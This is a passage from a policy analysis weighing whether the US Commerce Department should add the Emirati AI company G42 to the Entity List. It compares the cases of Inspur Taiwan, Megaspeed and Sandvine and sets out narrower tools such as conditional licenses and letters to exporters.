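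G42's plan to become a US company could complicate adding it to the Entity List. Section 744.11 does not allow BIS to list a "U.S. person", which under the EAR includes a company organized under American law. If G42 put a Delaware company at the top of the group, BIS could not list that company under this section, but it could still list the Emirati subsidiaries that run the data centers.

### What should ending the ties change?

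BIS can remove a company from the Entity List if it has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. A company that ended its Chinese ties could therefore qualify for removal even if the original listing was justified.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a precedent for listing a partner country's company in February 2024, when it added Sandvine, a Canadian network-technology company, because the Egyptian government had used its products for censorship and surveillance. BIS removed Sandvine that October, after the company had changed its leadership and begun to leave dozens of countries. Chinese companies can also be removed. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed one after BIS reviewed additional information.

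G42 would have a harder time than Sandvine proving that it had changed, because outsiders can find out whether Sandvine still has a contract in a given country but cannot see who rents G42's chips. To support its removal from the list, G42 would probably have to give officials its customer list and usage logs, and let an independent party check them.

If a company promises to end its ties to sanctioned Chinese firms, BIS should delay listing it, and if the company verifiably ends them, BIS should usually not list it at all. If BIS listed companies even after they reformed, other firms would have little reason to give up their Chinese partners. But earlier cooperation should not protect a company that breaks its promise after receiving American chips.

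### Real listings outside China

BIS has often listed companies in places that cooperate with Washington. In March 2025 it added Inspur Taiwan, a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur Group, which it had listed in March 2023. BIS said that Inspur Taiwan and five sister companies had contributed to supercomputers for military use, including by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods.

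The two-year gap between the listings is a good argument for the Affiliates Rule. If Inspur Group owned at least half of its Taiwanese unit, the rule would have covered the unit from the start. But companies can adapt to ownership rules too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. Honor could then resume dealings with American companies, although Huawei had reportedly transferred research teams and technology to it.

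Taiwan's government did not publicly defend Inspur Taiwan. *Taiwan to probe local unit of China's Inspur added to U.S. blacklist* (Liu and Mazzetta, 2025) reports that Economics Minister Kuo Jyh-huei promised to investigate the company and penalize it if it had broken the law. His ministry would also look into which American regulations the company was accused of violating, which suggests that Washington had not told the ministry.

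Megaspeed is a closer comparison because it officially had no Chinese parent. On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was listing Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The six included Megaspeed's Singaporean parent, Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say any diversion took place. The charges against Shuwei Shao followed about two weeks later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and had already hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance.

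| Company | Location | Connection to China | BIS's ground for listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Taiwan | Taiwan | Subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Contributing to military supercomputers |
| Megaspeed | Singapore | Once part of a Chinese game company | Risk of chip diversion |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Owned by Alibaba | Risk of chip diversion |
| G42 | UAE | Past suppliers, partners and investments | Not listed |

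The listing came 17 months after American officials visited Megaspeed and Nvidia stopped selling to it. An earlier listing would have bound every supplier, not just Nvidia. In *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Pereira reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay because Commerce "had the pen". Commerce does draft the listings, but any department on the committee that votes on them could have proposed Megaspeed, and a majority could have overruled Commerce. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, had proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days.

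Lawyers and former officials also dispute how far the listing reaches. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain American technology. Inspur Taiwan's listing has that footnote. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made. BIS has the better argument about the chips, because a separate rule already covers foreign-made ones. McGuire's point could still matter for less sensitive foreign-made equipment, such as some data center networking hardware.

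Singapore, like Taiwan, chose not to defend the company. A week before the listing, Singapore's government said it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to evade other countries' laws. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government was responding to the new chip rule for five countries and was discussing the details with American officials.

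These cases show that a partnership can survive a listing, but they are an imperfect guide to how the UAE would react. Inspur Taiwan belonged to a Chinese company, and Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed. G42 is so close to the UAE's rulers that the Emirati government would probably see a listing as an attack on itself.

### The case for listing G42

Gallagher made the best-known request to consider a listing. Others have criticized G42's access to chips without making that request. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, attacked the July 2026 rule and called for Lutnick to testify about its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Someone can oppose license-free sales to G42 and still think BIS should approve some sales under a license.

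A listing would deter other companies from helping the Chinese military. The penalty is too small if a firm can give that help and then buy all the American chips it wants after changing suppliers. This argument is persuasive if the missile intelligence is right. However, the threat of losing access works best before BIS carries it out. Once listed, G42 would have less to lose from working with Huawei, and it would doubt that good behavior could get it off the list, because removal requires a unanimous vote.

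Weak verification is another argument for listing G42, but it applies equally to data centers in Norway or Virginia. Neither an inspection nor a location check can show whose model a chip is training, so the only certain way to prevent misuse is to withhold the chip. G42's history of ties to sanctioned Chinese companies justifies extra caution, but before listing the company, BIS could require better access to its customer records and block sales if G42 did not provide it.

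Supporters can also appeal to equal treatment. In the same set of listings as Inspur Taiwan, BIS included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes. If American agencies had intelligence that a company in Shenzhen had helped to improve missiles, BIS would probably list it readily. It is hard to explain to Chinese companies, or to American voters, why the same conduct should be acceptable from a company in Abu Dhabi.

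The best argument for treating G42 differently from a Chinese firm is that the Entity List exists to reduce risk, and a firm's location affects that risk. American officials can work with the Emirati government to inspect G42 and correct problems, which is much harder in China. This justifies different treatment only while the Emirati government keeps cooperating and Washington gets reliable information as a result.

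### The case against

Listing G42 would probably make it harder for the US government to monitor the company. G42 accepted American visits and security requirements because it wanted chips. If BIS cut off the supply, G42 would have less reason to keep accepting them, while tens of thousands of chips might remain in Abu Dhabi. Supporters of a listing can answer that G42 would have to cooperate even more to get off the list. That might work if officials told G42 exactly what to do, as they apparently did with their list of demands in 2023.

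Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the present arrangement, saying that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 has an obvious interest in that view because it can now buy chips without a license.

Others worry that a listing would push the partner country toward Huawei. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, defended the Gulf chip deals in 2025 partly by arguing that refusing to sell would push those countries toward China. The concern is realistic, since Huawei already offers AI services in the UAE. But Huawei's chips are in short supply even in China, and G42 had reasons to prefer Nvidia's before Washington applied any pressure. Huawei could probably replace only part of what G42 would lose over the next few years, though the argument becomes stronger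 after that.

The damage to the security partnership could be larger. In July 2026, Commerce cited decades of cooperation with the UAE against Iran and its allies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). If BIS blacklisted Sheikh Tahnoon's company, G42, American diplomats would then have to ask him for more such help. Critics can fairly reply that help against Iran isn't evidence about whether chips are diverted to China. BIS also listed organizations in the UAE in March 2025, although blacklisting G42 would be a much bigger step.

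American suppliers would lose sales. On the lower reading, G42's 2025 license covered 35,000 GPUs, worth about $1.2 billion at $35,000 each, and newer chips cost more. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI among the American companies with extensive business ties to G42. Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else as long as demand exceeds supply. Microsoft would have more trouble, since it owns part of G42 and supplies the cloud service for G42's essential systems. But it knew about the Chinese ties when it invested, so its losses are a weak reason to keep G42 off the list.

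Much of the evidence is also secret. The committee can rely on unpublished intelligence, and BIS often gives its reasons in a sentence or two. G42 could deny the missile allegation but would have trouble disproving it without knowing which software the agencies meant, when the software left the company and who received it. American officials could show the Emirati government more of the evidence in private. They already discussed some of their concerns with G42's chief executive during the CIA's review.

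The argument that the UAE could evade a listing by moving the business to another company is less convincing, because BIS could refuse that company a license. Sheikh Tahnoon could have a sister company order the chips, and the Affiliates Rule would not apply to it, but an Emirati company that is not on the approved list still needs a license for advanced chips. Moving G42's existing chips to the sister company would also need a license.

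### Tools short of a full listing

BIS has several ways to restrict G42 without giving up all cooperation.

| Tool | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| License with conditions | Let BIS review each order and require reports, customer checks and inspections | BIS still has to enforce the conditions after delivery |
| Letters to exporters | Require selected suppliers to get a license | Suppliers without a letter are unaffected |
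| Unverified List | Warn exporters that BIS could not complete a check | BIS needs an unsuccessful check first |
| Time-limited approval | Let BIS reconsider in April 2027 | No review of orders until then |
| Narrow listing | Cover only advanced chips, with case-by-case review | Still a public blacklisting, and hard to reverse |

Licenses with conditions would be the most useful of these, because they would restore the review of orders that BIS gave up in July 2026. They would also delay shipments, which matters when a company is waiting for servers for its data center. BIS could shorten the delays by approving a year's supply at once and releasing the chips in stages, with an inspection between stages.

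Letters to individual exporters are faster than adding a firm to the Entity List. Section 744.11 lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. A senior official can give the notice by phone and confirm it in writing within two working days. If the risk is that the customer is a front for a listed company, BIS doesn't have to list the customer.

BIS could restrict G42 by sending letters to its suppliers without a public announcement, which would make the restriction easier for the Emirati government to accept. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the servers that hold them, so a dozen letters might cover most of the supply. But a reseller that had not received a letter could still ship to G42 lawfully, so BIS would have to keep sending letters to more companies.

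BIS can also withdraw a letter quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS told makers of chip-design software in 2025 that they needed licenses for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. This flexibility could be useful with G42, but it also makes a security restriction easier to trade away for something unrelated to security.

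The Unverified List would suit a case in which BIS could not complete an end-use check, and nobody has publicly reported that this happened at G42. Adding the company merely because officials distrusted it would misuse the list. If the UAE did block a check, adding G42 would be a reasonable first response.

BIS can use the April 2027 deadline to add the reporting and inspection conditions it left out in July 2026, without accusing G42 of anything. It could also require G42 to let an independent auditor read its usage logs, and would learn something if G42 refused.

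The committee sets the license requirement and review policy for each entity, so it could list G42 narrowly by requiring licenses only for advanced chips and reviewing applications case by case. In practice, this would have much the same effect as ending G42's exemption, but it would embarrass the Emirati government more and take a unanimous vote to undo. BIS would therefore do better to reserve the Entity List for cases with clearer evidence, such as a blocked inspection or a transfer to a barred user after G42's 2023 promises.
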